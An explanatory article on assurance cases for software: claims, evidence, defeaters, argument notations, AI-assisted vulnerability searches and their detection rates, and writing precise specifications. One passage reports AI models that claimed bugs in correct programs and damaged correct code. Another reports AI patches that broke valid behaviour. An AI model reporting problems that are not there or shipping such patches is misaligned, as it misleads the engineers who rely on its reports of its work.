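# Assurance cases and evidence that software is trustworthy

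## What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a documented argument, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment. The property is often safety. Engineers write such cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft, and in those industries they usually use the older name, "safety case". The property can also be security, reliability or the correctness of a program.

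Definitions vary slightly in strictness. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), requires "a convincing and sound argument for a claim". "Sound" has its logical meaning here, so the conclusion must follow from the premises and the premises must be true. This is hard to establish for a real system in its operating environment. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998) requires only a "convincing and valid" argument that a system is "adequately safe".

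Every assurance case has three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings, and the top claim is the one the whole case is meant to establish. Evidence is an observation, measurement, test result, review or proof that supports a claim. The argument, which other assurance methods tend to leave out, is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

### A small case about testing

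Suppose a company has run a large number of random tests on a program and wants to rely on the results. Before anyone draws conclusions about the program, somebody has to show that the test campaign itself was sound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for a stricter style of assurance case, split this claim into subclaims:

- The test oracle is sound. (The oracle is the means of deciding whether the outcome of a test is correct.)
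- The test procedure is sound, so that the tests ran as planned and the log shows what really happened.
- The tested software is the software that the company ships.

Each of these needs evidence. For the last, matching digital fingerprints of the tested and shipped files would be enough. For the procedure, an inspection of the test scripts might be enough. For the oracle, the company might offer a report of how well the oracle performed when engineers checked it.

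Even if all three subclaims are true, the campaign is sound only if nothing else could have spoiled it. For example, the tests may have run on a laptop while the product runs on a different processor, where the same code behaves differently. The claim that the list of threats is complete is a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the subclaims to imply their parent claim. Side-claims are easy to overlook because they concern whatever is missing from the list. They need evidence like any other claim, just as a safety engineer has to support the claim that a list of hazards is complete.

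A defeater is a doubt or piece of counter-evidence that, if it stands, undermines a claim or a step of the argument. Suppose the engineers checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of the program, but the requirements have changed a little since then. Their report is accurate, but an oracle that misjudges the new requirements would have produced the same report. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the report has no value as evidence unless the engineers know more about the oracle's structure and how the requirements changed. Philosophers call this kind of doubt an undercutting defeater. It breaks the link between the evidence and the claim but leaves open whether the claim is true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a logged test in which the program gave a wrong answer and the oracle passed it.

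The engineers can show that a defeater is mistaken, repair the system or the case (here by checking the oracle again), or examine the defeater and knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. Every case has some residual doubts. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the doubts that ruin a case are those that nobody noticed and those that somebody noticed but made no decision about.

A testing campaign can be sound and still find fifty failures. The claim that the testing was sound is therefore only one branch of a larger assurance case, whose top claim is about the program.

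### Terms that are easy to confuse

Verifying software means checking that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the software must do. Validating it means checking that the specification is right for the job. The oracle in the example compares outcomes with the requirements, so the campaign can only verify the software. If a requirement is wrong, the oracle will accept the wrong behaviour every time. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) reported that investigators had not yet traced any serious aircraft incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software. An assurance case for software usually has correctness as its top claim. Safety is a property of the whole system, so someone has to argue separately that correct software makes for a safe aircraft.

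Safety, security and reliability are also distinct, and a system can have one without the others. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm to people or their surroundings. Security is the ability to preserve a property such as confidentiality when somebody is trying to break it. Reliability is the probability that the system does its job, over a stated period or each time it is needed. Bishop and Bloomfield list reliability and security as separate attributes, alongside fail-safety (reaching a harmless state when something breaks) and functional correctness, each with its own claims. A protection system that shuts a reactor down at every flicker of a sensor may be safe, but it will often interrupt the supply of electricity. A server can run for years without a fault and still be compromised by the first attacker who sends it a malformed request, since such requests rarely arrive by accident.

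A certificate records an authority's decision that a system has met the authority's requirements. An assurance case sets out reasons on which the authority might base that decision. Either can exist without the other. A company may write a case purely for its own engineers. Aviation authorities certify aircraft software largely against DO-178C, a set of industry guidelines with 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby points out that the guidelines contain no explicit explanation of why meeting these objectives is enough. Following a standard for assurance cases doesn't certify anything about the system either. The 2022 standard from ISO/IEC/IEEE fixes the structure and vocabulary of a case but places no requirements on the quality of its contents, so readers must judge whether the evidence suffices. A case also has to change with the system. If the company in the example ships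 a new version, the fingerprints no longer match and that branch of the argument fails, even if the company holds a certificate.

### From lists of measures to arguments

Early safety laws prescribed remedies for specific dangers. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Such rules work well for preventing a repeat of a past accident, but less well for preventing new kinds of accident.

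In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk be responsible for controlling it, with regulations that set goals and leave the methods open. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) gives the committee's two objections to prescribed measures: companies complied without thinking and so missed other ways to reduce risk, and lawmaking was so slow that rules were often out of date before or shortly after they took effect. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 built on the committee's report. After an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people that same year, the new Health and Safety Executive drafted regulations that would require hazardous plants to produce what amounted to a safety case. Offshore oil kept an older permit system until an explosion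 on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988 and the public inquiry recommended safety cases there as well.

The explicit argument in an assurance case came from the nuclear industry, where British engineers had been writing safety cases as narratives since the 1950s. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown. According to Rushby, the engineers working on the safety case realised they had no good way to include computer systems in it. They developed the "structured safety case", which had to contain an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals. For some years these arguments were written in prose and were hard to find. Researchers at the University of York reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument.

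It is hard to establish whether assurance cases make systems safer. Within a decade of the change offshore, reportable accidents in the British industry had fallen by more than 75 per cent, but this before-and-after comparison has no control group, and much else may have changed on the platforms in that time. In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research in *Safety Cases* and found very little that tests whether effort spent on a case does more good than the same effort spent on other safety work. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, missed obvious risks, and Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a regime that had slid into "paper safety".

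Making the case can take a lot of work. Assessing the software of the protection system at Canada's Darlington reactor took around 50 person-years, and the delay to start-up cost many millions of dollars in lost income. Bishop and Bloomfield estimated that the assessment probably took more effort than developing the software. They proposed building the case alongside the design, so that developers can drop a design early if the case for it is too hard to make.

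Since then the method has spread beyond its first industries. The US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps for a safety case, and researchers have published argument patterns for machine learning. "Assurance case" became the general name as top claims came to cover security and other properties as well as safety. Bloomfield and Rushby think that cases have worked well for traditional safety-critical systems, but by 2020 they had seen them work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning and for applications where security is the main concern.

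### Two notations for one argument

Two notations for drawing arguments as diagrams, so that they are no longer buried in text, emerged in Britain in the 1990s. Both remain in use. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) came from Adelard, a London company, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came from the University of York. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, an account of the work for Britain's national research assessment, says GSN's design grew out of industrial users' wish to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. The York researchers combined the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument with a way of writing software requirements as a hierarchy of goals.

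Either notation can express the test-campaign argument. The GSN column uses the terms and shapes from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

| Part of the argument | In the example | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The test campaign is sound | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| Reasoning step | Why the subclaims suffice | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram), optional |
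| Evidence | The report on the oracle | Evidence (rectangle) | Solution (circle) |
| Side-claim | There are no other threats to soundness | Side-claim, also called a side-warrant | Assumption (oval marked A), or a further goal |

GSN and CAE diagrams look more different than they are. A rectangle means a claim in GSN and evidence in CAE, and arrows run from a claim down to its support in GSN but from the support up to the claim in CAE. How the notations treat reasoning matters more. GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its subgoals, with no strategy between them, when the connection is presumed to be obvious. Rushby objects that different readers may then supply different reasons for the connection. A GSN assumption is by definition a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, so drawing "there are no other threats" as an assumption exempts the weakest point of the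 example from needing evidence. An author who wants to support it can draw it as a goal.

Both notations can now record doubts. The 2021 edition of GSN added a way to argue against a claim inside the diagram, and *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds defeaters to CAE. A diagram makes it easier for a critic to find the step to attack, but it does not make the argument true, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group itself warns.

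### Three sources of evidence

Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish qualitative arguments, based on compliance with rules and the skill of the staff, from probabilistic arguments, based on statistics, and deterministic arguments, such as formal proofs. For software, these correspond roughly to evidence about how people made it, how it behaves when it runs, and what can be proved about it mathematically. Two independent arguments for the same claim can make it more robust, because the claim may still be supported if one of them is flawed.

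Records of reviews, coding rules, staff experience and development procedures are available before the program has run. They can support claims about properties such as maintainability, for which test runs provide little evidence. They are only indirect evidence of how the program behaves, because a careful team can follow every rule and still release software with a fault.

Tests and operating records come from running the real program on a real machine, and they can be used to estimate measures such as the failure rate. They cover only the inputs that occurred, so they are a poor guide to rare cases and to uses unlike those tested or recorded.

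A proof can cover every input the specification allows, including inputs no tester would think to try. But it depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold for the real software, including the specification, the model of the machine, the program that checks the proof and any unverified code.

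## What a search for vulnerabilities can and cannot show

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. People search for vulnerabilities by reading code, attacking their own products and fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to cause crashes or other faults. All of these methods can give stronger evidence that a program has flaws than that it has none. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at a NATO conference in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." One input that makes a program misbehave proves that it has a flaw, but even after a million harmless inputs, the next one could still cause a fault.

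Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs holds only for bugs that somebody has confirmed. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had several AI models repair programs repeatedly, and they consistently reported bugs in programs that had none. They also damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. An input that anyone can use to make the program fail is much better evidence of a bug than a plausible description of one.

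A search that finds no vulnerabilities is weak evidence that none exist, mainly because nobody knows how good the searcher is. A reviewer's failure to find flaws counts for something if that reviewer catches nine in ten of the flaws that colleagues plant in similar code, but for almost nothing if the reviewer catches only one in twenty.

### What AI searches now find

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced Project Glasswing. According to IT Brew, the project let more than 40 companies search their own code with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the year to 2 November 2026:

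| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they examined, but they had examined only a sixth of the total, and Anthropic gives priority to the most severe. The 94 per cent also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent a further 3,225 reports to maintainers without the outside check. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three totals fell between October and November, largely because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of one another.

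VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, questioned the success rate five months into the project, when Anthropic's ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. It cited curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, where only one of five reported findings was confirmed as a vulnerability.

The patches are harder to dispute. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches. By November the reports had tripled and the patches had risen more than sixfold, but only about one in eight reported vulnerabilities had a patch. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check findings, report them and write fixes.

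A period in which few vulnerabilities are found can be weak evidence that software is secure, as Mozilla's results with its Firefox browser show. Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in April 2026, against a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mythos Preview had identified 271 of them. Firefox's code can't have worsened that much in a month, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* calls the bugs "latent". Most of them were presumably there throughout 2025, when the low counts reflected what searchers could find at the time.

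AI searches also find different kinds of flaw. NOVA, a system built by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched 3,915 open-source projects in two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 8 per cent fall into categories that fuzzers handle well, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Most of the rest never cause a crash. For example, a program may check who a user is but not whether that user is allowed to do what they are asking. The company has not named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the total.

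None of these counts includes the flaws that the search missed, and they also depend on how much effort went into the search. In *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, a developer's account of working with coding agents, Lawson (2026) says that the agents find about as many bugs in a complex system as one asks for, and that the real question is when to stop.

### A search with known answers

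Researchers can measure what a search misses by running it on code whose bugs they already know. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) does this for logic bugs. A logic bug violates an invariant, a rule that the program should always obey. The program may keep running and give a wrong answer, which an ordinary fuzzer can't detect because it relies on crashes as its test oracle. A crash signals a fault in almost any program, but recognising a wrong answer requires knowing the right one.

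Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes trials using 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix. In the blind trials, the model had to work out which rules the code should obey. In the informed trials, the researchers told it the rule that the bug violated.

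The model made three attempts at each bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. A bug counted as rediscovered if any input produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions. The researchers assumed such an input reflected a correct understanding of the bug, so a lucky guess would also have counted.

| Method | Blind, of 21 | Informed, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
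| Code review: the model reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof: the model reasons about whether the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution: a tool works out which inputs reach a given point in the code | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates the tool's contribution. The model found those bugs while reading the source, and the tool confirmed only two of them.

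Newer models found more of the 21 bugs in blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026) adds in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13.

The trials also found 316 distinct bugs outside the benchmark, all in the old versions of the four projects. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A language model checked the bugs and removed duplicates, so the total may include some errors. Still, the searches found about fifteen other bugs for every one in the benchmark, so a search that found only the benchmark's 21 bugs would have missed most of the bugs in the software.

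### What a stated rule is worth

With the same model and the same code, supplying the rule raised the number of bugs found by code review from 11 to 20, and by informal proof from 8 to 21. Without the rule, the model has to guess what the programmers intended before it can notice that the code does something else. The researchers single out making this guess from source code alone as a continuing difficulty.

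Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* found a similar gap in a simpler experiment. Five models wrote code for ten situations that often cause failures in live services, then reviewed their own work, over 3,000 trials. They caught the critical problem 13 per cent of the time. One task was to write code that retries a failed request after a delay. The models' code made every client wait equally long, so thousands of clients could retry at once and overwhelm a recovering server. The models usually missed this in an open-ended review. But they all explained the problem and how to fix it when asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called simultaneously.

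Both experiments probably exaggerate how much a stated rule would help in practice, because the people asking already knew where the bug was. An engineer who writes down twenty rules for a new program doesn't know which of them the program breaks, or whether the rule it breaks is on the list. The informed results are closer to an upper limit on what can be expected when someone has stated exactly the right property.

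Some programs do have clear public rules. The Rust compiler should reject any program in the safe part of the language that could touch memory it has already released. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel should accept only programs that are safe to run there. Anthropic's researchers used informal proofs to find several dozen violations in the compiler and more than 100 in the verifier. One verifier bug had been there since 2020 and let a local user gain extra privileges.

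A stated rule can also give a fuzzer a target. In a system called Code-Augur, a model writes its assumptions into the source code as assertions, which are checks that stop the program if they fail. A fuzzer is then rewarded for getting closer to breaking an assertion. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that Code-Augur found 34 to 370 per cent more bugs than leading AI systems on two benchmarks. The fuzzer in Anthropic's study also had checks written by a model, but it found only one bug even with the rule supplied, so how a fuzzer uses a rule seems to matter too.

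### How many bugs might remain

A simple model shows what these detection rates mean for an assurance case. Suppose the number of undiscovered bugs in a program follows a Poisson distribution with mean *L*. (This distribution describes counts of events that occur independently at some average rate.) Suppose also that a search finds each bug with probability *r*, independently of the others, and that engineers correctly fix everything it finds. The number of missed bugs then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *L*(1 − *r*), and

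chance that no bugs remain = exp(−*L*(1 − *r*)).

This example uses *L* = 10 and takes *r* from the study's results for code review. Blind review found 11 of 21 bugs, so *r* is about 0.52. On average 4.8 bugs remain, and the chance that none remain is exp(−4.8), or about 1 per cent. Informed review found 20 of 21, so *r* is about 0.95. On average half a bug remains, and the chance of none is exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent. Even after a search that finds nearly all the bugs, the claim that none remain is only slightly more likely to be true than false. To raise the chance to 99 per cent, the search would have to find 999 bugs in every 1,000.

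The formula does not include the number of bugs the search found, so if *L* and *r* are known, a search that finds twelve bugs and one that finds none leave the same chance that others remain. In practice nobody knows *L*, and a clean search is evidence that it is small. Suppose the engineers think *L* is either 10 or 1. A search with *r* = 0.52 has a 0.6 per cent chance of finding nothing if *L* is 10 and a 59 per cent chance if *L* is 1, so a clean result strongly favours 1. With *r* = 0.05 the chances are 61 and 95 per cent, so a clean result only slightly favours 1.

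Searching again with the same tool usually helps less than one might hope. If each of 10 bugs has a 52 per cent chance of being found in each search, an average of 2.3 remain after two searches. If instead five are easy to find, with a 99 per cent chance, and five are hard, with a 5 per cent chance, the average chance is still 52 per cent, but 4.5 bugs remain on average, nearly all of them hard. The study's count of 11 bugs already combines three attempts at each.

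*r* is probably lower in a real program than on any benchmark. The bugs in a benchmark are ones that somebody has found. Every earlier search has missed the unknown bugs in a mature program, so they are likely to be harder to find on average.

Models may also remember published bugs. When the researchers asked about the 21 bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed after that. There were nine bugs that no model recognised, and Mythos 5.2 found five of them in blind review, compared with ten of the other twelve. With *L* = 10, using this detection rate of 5 in 9 instead of its overall rate of 15 in 21 lowers the chance that no bugs remain from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. Memory may not explain the whole difference, since Opus 4.5 recalled none of the 21 bugs but also did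 worse on those nine, finding one of them and four of the other twelve.

The sample of 21 bugs is also small. The blind result of 11 out of 21 has a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 32 to 72 per cent. That interval does not account for memory or for differences between these four projects and other software.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

For random searches there is a way to estimate the chance of seeing something new without a list of known bugs. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking, and ecologists later used it to judge how many species a survey had missed. In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed treating fuzzing in the same way, with a program's behaviours in place of species. The Good-Turing estimate is

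chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ behaviours seen exactly once ÷ inputs tried.

Suppose a fuzzer runs a million random inputs, none of which causes a crash, and records the path that each takes through the code. Fifty paths turn up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 50 divided by 1,000,000, or one in 20,000. This works because if one of the million inputs were removed at random, its path would be new to the rest only if that path had occurred once, which is true of 50 of the inputs. If a crash can happen only on a path that the fuzzer has not yet recorded, the chance that the next input causes one is at most about one in 20,000.

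The estimate applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the first million. When those inputs resemble ordinary use, related statistics can support a claim about reliability. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose a program misbehaves only when an eight-byte field contains one particular value. A fuzzer that fills the field at random would need about 18 billion billion tries on average to hit it, so the bug adds practically nothing to the estimated risk, but an attacker who reads the code can supply the value on the first try.

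Many modern fuzzers break the assumption because they change how they choose inputs as they discover new paths. The step from new paths to crashes also leaves out logic bugs, which may never crash the program.

### Does patching use up the supply?

If software contains a limited number of bugs, better searches might eventually let developers remove nearly all of them. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, calling the defects "finite" and saying that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla had also seen no bug from Mythos that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that there were no deeper flaws that humans could not find. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, told IT Brew that Glasswing was a chance to "drain the swamp" before attackers have equally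 good models.

Long before AI could find bugs, researchers were arguing about whether finding them noticeably reduces the number left. In 2005 Eric Rescorla examined vulnerability records for several operating systems and found no good evidence that it did. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied seven and a half years of reports for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found that reports of flaws in the oldest code had declined, although the typical flaw had taken more than two years to find. Reports can also decline because searchers have found all the flaws they are able to find, even if others remain. In 2026 the AI model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD.

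Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes the opposing case. Attackers need only one good bug, while defenders have to find them all, and attackers can use the same models. Galois concludes that developers should prove critical software correct. It sells such work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but attackers do have the advantage it describes. More recent results from software already heavily searched for bugs support its pessimism about the present. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* described five attacks that an unreleased model had built against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux.

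Patching can exhaust the supply of vulnerabilities only if the patches work. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University tested AI agents on 112 real security bugs. The newest model stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time but passed the project maintainers' tests only about 61 per cent of the time. Some patches rejected any unusual input, including input that the program should accept. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tried two leading models on six complex vulnerabilities, with little success. The models often blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw or changed how the program behaved.

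In the earlier calculation, with *L* = 10 and *r* = 0.95, the chance that no bugs remain falls from 61 to 23 per cent if one fix in ten leaves or introduces a bug.

Both sides could be right about different software. If nobody changes a program, repeated searches can eliminate the bugs that the searchers are able to find. Active development keeps adding new ones. If developers add five bugs a month and a monthly search finds 52 per cent of those present, the number left after each search settles at about 4.6, compared with about 0.3 if the search finds 95 per cent. Better searching greatly reduces the number left, but it never settles at zero while the code keeps changing.

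### Using search results in an assurance case

A confirmed bug is a defeater in an assurance case. The violations in the eBPF verifier, for example, rebut the claim that it accepts only safe programs. Fixing the bug answers that defeater, provided someone checks the repair against the intended behaviour as well as the original crash. The engineers also need to ask why their earlier evidence didn't reveal the bug. If a code review approved the faulty function, the bug casts doubt on everything else that review approved.

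A search that finds no vulnerabilities shows only that a particular searcher, with a particular budget, found no violation of a stated property in a particular version of the software. How strongly this supports the claim that no violation exists depends on how likely the searcher was to find one if it existed, so the assurance case also needs evidence about the searcher. If the searcher is an AI model, engineers can test it on newly planted bugs, or on bugs disclosed after its training, and count how many it finds. Planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones, which leaves some doubt about how well the model finds natural bugs.

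This evidence also becomes weaker as models improve. Sonnet 4.5 found one bug in 21, so a blind review in which it found nothing would be much weaker evidence than the same result from Mythos 5.2, even if the code had not changed.

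## Stating the claim: property, environment and specification

The top claim of an assurance case has to be about a particular program, property and environment. "This software is trustworthy" cannot serve as the top claim, because no observation would prove it false.

### From a vague claim to one that could be false

Suppose a hospital claims its password checker is trustworthy. The program receives a user name and a password, looks up the user's record in a database and returns yes or no. The hospital has to settle six things before evidence could refute its claim.

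| Part of the claim | For the password checker | Risk if the claim omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, identified by the fingerprints of the installed program and its configuration files | The evidence may concern a different program |
| Property | Accepts a log-in if, and only if, the password matches the user's record | Nobody can say what counts as a failure |
| Permitted inputs | Any sequence of bytes | An attacker may send something nobody considered |
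| Environment | A named processor and operating system, an undamaged database, at most 500 requests a second | The program may fail on another machine or under a heavier load |
| Attacker's powers | Can send requests and time the replies, but cannot read the server's memory or change the database | People can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope |
| Tolerated failure rate | None for wrong passwords; one in 1,000 for slow or failed log-ins with the right password | A single slow reply refutes the claim |

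These choices produce two claims. The first is that release 4.2, in the stated environment, never accepts a wrong password, whatever requests an attacker with the stated powers sends. The second is that it accepts a correct password within half a second in at least 999 of 1,000 ordinary log-ins. A single accepted wrong password would refute the first claim, but refuting the second requires counting failures over many log-ins. The first claim allows no failures because a failure rate depends on how often each input occurs, and attackers choose their inputs.

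Small differences in wording matter. If the property were "accepts a log-in only if the password matches", a program that rejected everyone would satisfy it. The hospital could limit the permitted inputs to passwords of up to 100 characters. That would make the claim easier to establish, but the case would need a side-claim that something stops longer passwords from reaching the program.

The more complicated a program is, the more engineers have to decide before proving anything about it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Engineers have to choose a property to prove, such as memory safety or delivery of items in the order they arrived. They also have to state whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations always finish without interruption.

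The version has to cover data as well as code. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an updated configuration file. A flaw in the file caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals, banks and airlines, with estimated damages of over $5 billion. According to Shaw's paraphrase of the company's initial analysis, in the software engineering keynote *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), CrowdStrike had validated its last code release in February, and the July release contained only data. Evidence about the February code did not cover the combination of code and data that customers were running in July.

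### Properties in order of how much they promise

| Property | For the password checker | Can engineers write it formally? |
|---|---|---|
| No crash or memory error | No request makes the program crash or use memory it shouldn't | Yes, in much the same way for every program |
| No leak of secrets | Replies and their timing reveal nothing about a stored password except whether a guess was right | Yes, once they list what an attacker can observe |
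| Correct output | The program accepts exactly the matching passwords | Yes, if the task has a precise definition |
| Acceptable timing and resource use | It replies within half a second | Yes, but a proof needs an accurate model of the hardware, so engineers often measure instead |
| Fitness for purpose | The right staff can reach patient records when they need them, and nobody else can | Only in part |

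The formal version of secrecy compares two runs. If the requests are the same and only the stored passwords differ, an attacker should observe the same thing both times. The claim has to make an exception for the yes-or-no answer, since the attacker learns even from a "no" that one guess was wrong.

A property further down the table does not automatically include those above it. A checker that compares passwords letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch gives correct answers, but anyone who times it can learn how many letters of a guess were right. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies specifications that relate only inputs and outputs, deliberately leaving out memory layout and runtime errors. This omission matters for AI-written code, which often does its job but falls short on performance, security or numerical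 accuracy, according to the workshop report *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026).

### The world and the machine

In 1995 the software engineer Michael Jackson distinguished the world, where people have needs, from the machine they build to serve those needs. A requirement is a statement about the world, such as "only authorised staff can read patient records". A specification is a statement about the machine, such as "the program accepts a log-in if and only if the password matches". Meeting the specification achieves the requirement only if some assumptions about the world also hold, such as that staff don't share their passwords. An assurance case needs side-claims that these assumptions are true.

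Shaw illustrates the gap with an accident that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described in 1986. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor. The programmers took "controlled variables" to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the valve that let in the catalyst. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve. The program left the valve open, as its programmers intended, and the reactor overheated.

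In that case someone had at least written the requirement down. Shaw argues that much of what decides whether software is fit for its purpose is tacit, meaning that nobody has recorded it and often nobody is aware of it. At a chemical plant Shaw visited, a new control room displayed all the plant's data, but experienced operators had been anticipating problems from smells and changes in sound as they walked around. AI models learn from records, so they have little access to such knowledge. Burns and colleagues recommend developing tools that question users to bring out their unstated assumptions. This could recover what people know but forgot to mention, though probably not what they can't put into words.

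Shaw concludes that engineers should usually aim for "sufficient correctness". They should decide which properties matter for a given use and how much confidence each one needs, then choose the cheapest methods that provide it. They need more confidence when a failure could do more harm and when a person is less likely to notice a problem in time. Shaw proposes recording each property with its value, its credibility and its source. For example, a record would list a required delay of at most 10 milliseconds, 90 per cent of the time, alongside a benchmark result of 8 ± 2 milliseconds with high credibility and a field observation of 9 ± 5 milliseconds with low credibility.

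Narrow properties are still useful. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, point to seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires for every input. The proof removes a large class of doubts from every assurance case that relies on the kernel, though it doesn't show that seL4 is suitable for any particular product. Narrow claims also require less tacit knowledge. For example, "The program does not crash, whatever its configuration file contains" requires no knowledge of hospitals or airlines, and CrowdStrike's outage showed that this claim was false of its software.

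### Testing a specification

A formal specification usually has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each input. Either can be too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all four faults with a program that should find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, or return −1 if the number isn't there.

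| Fault | Example | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Requires each number to be larger than the last | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Precondition too loose | Does not require a sorted list | Accepts 3, 2, 3 |
| Postcondition too strict | Does not allow −1 | Rejects the right answer when the number is missing |
| Postcondition too loose | Allows any position that holds the number | Accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

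A postcondition that is too loose is especially dangerous, because a wrong program can then pass. A verifier offers no protection against this, because it only tries to prove that code meets its specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used 182 faulty pairings of an English requirement with a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 passed verification.

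Experts can miss errors when they review specifications. VERINA and CLEVER are benchmarks for Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, with reference specifications that people wrote or checked by hand. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports problems in 16 of VERINA's 189 tasks and 18 of CLEVER's 161. In 28 of these 34 cases, the postcondition was too loose.

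Reviewers who already know the requirement may read it into the specification. Amster and colleagues avoid this by having one AI model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. On the Dafny examples, the average of the rates for accepting good specifications and catching bad ones rose from 84 per cent with a single model to 93 per cent with two. In a variant, the second model also saw the specification. With the strongest model, this variant did almost no better than a single model given the same guidance.

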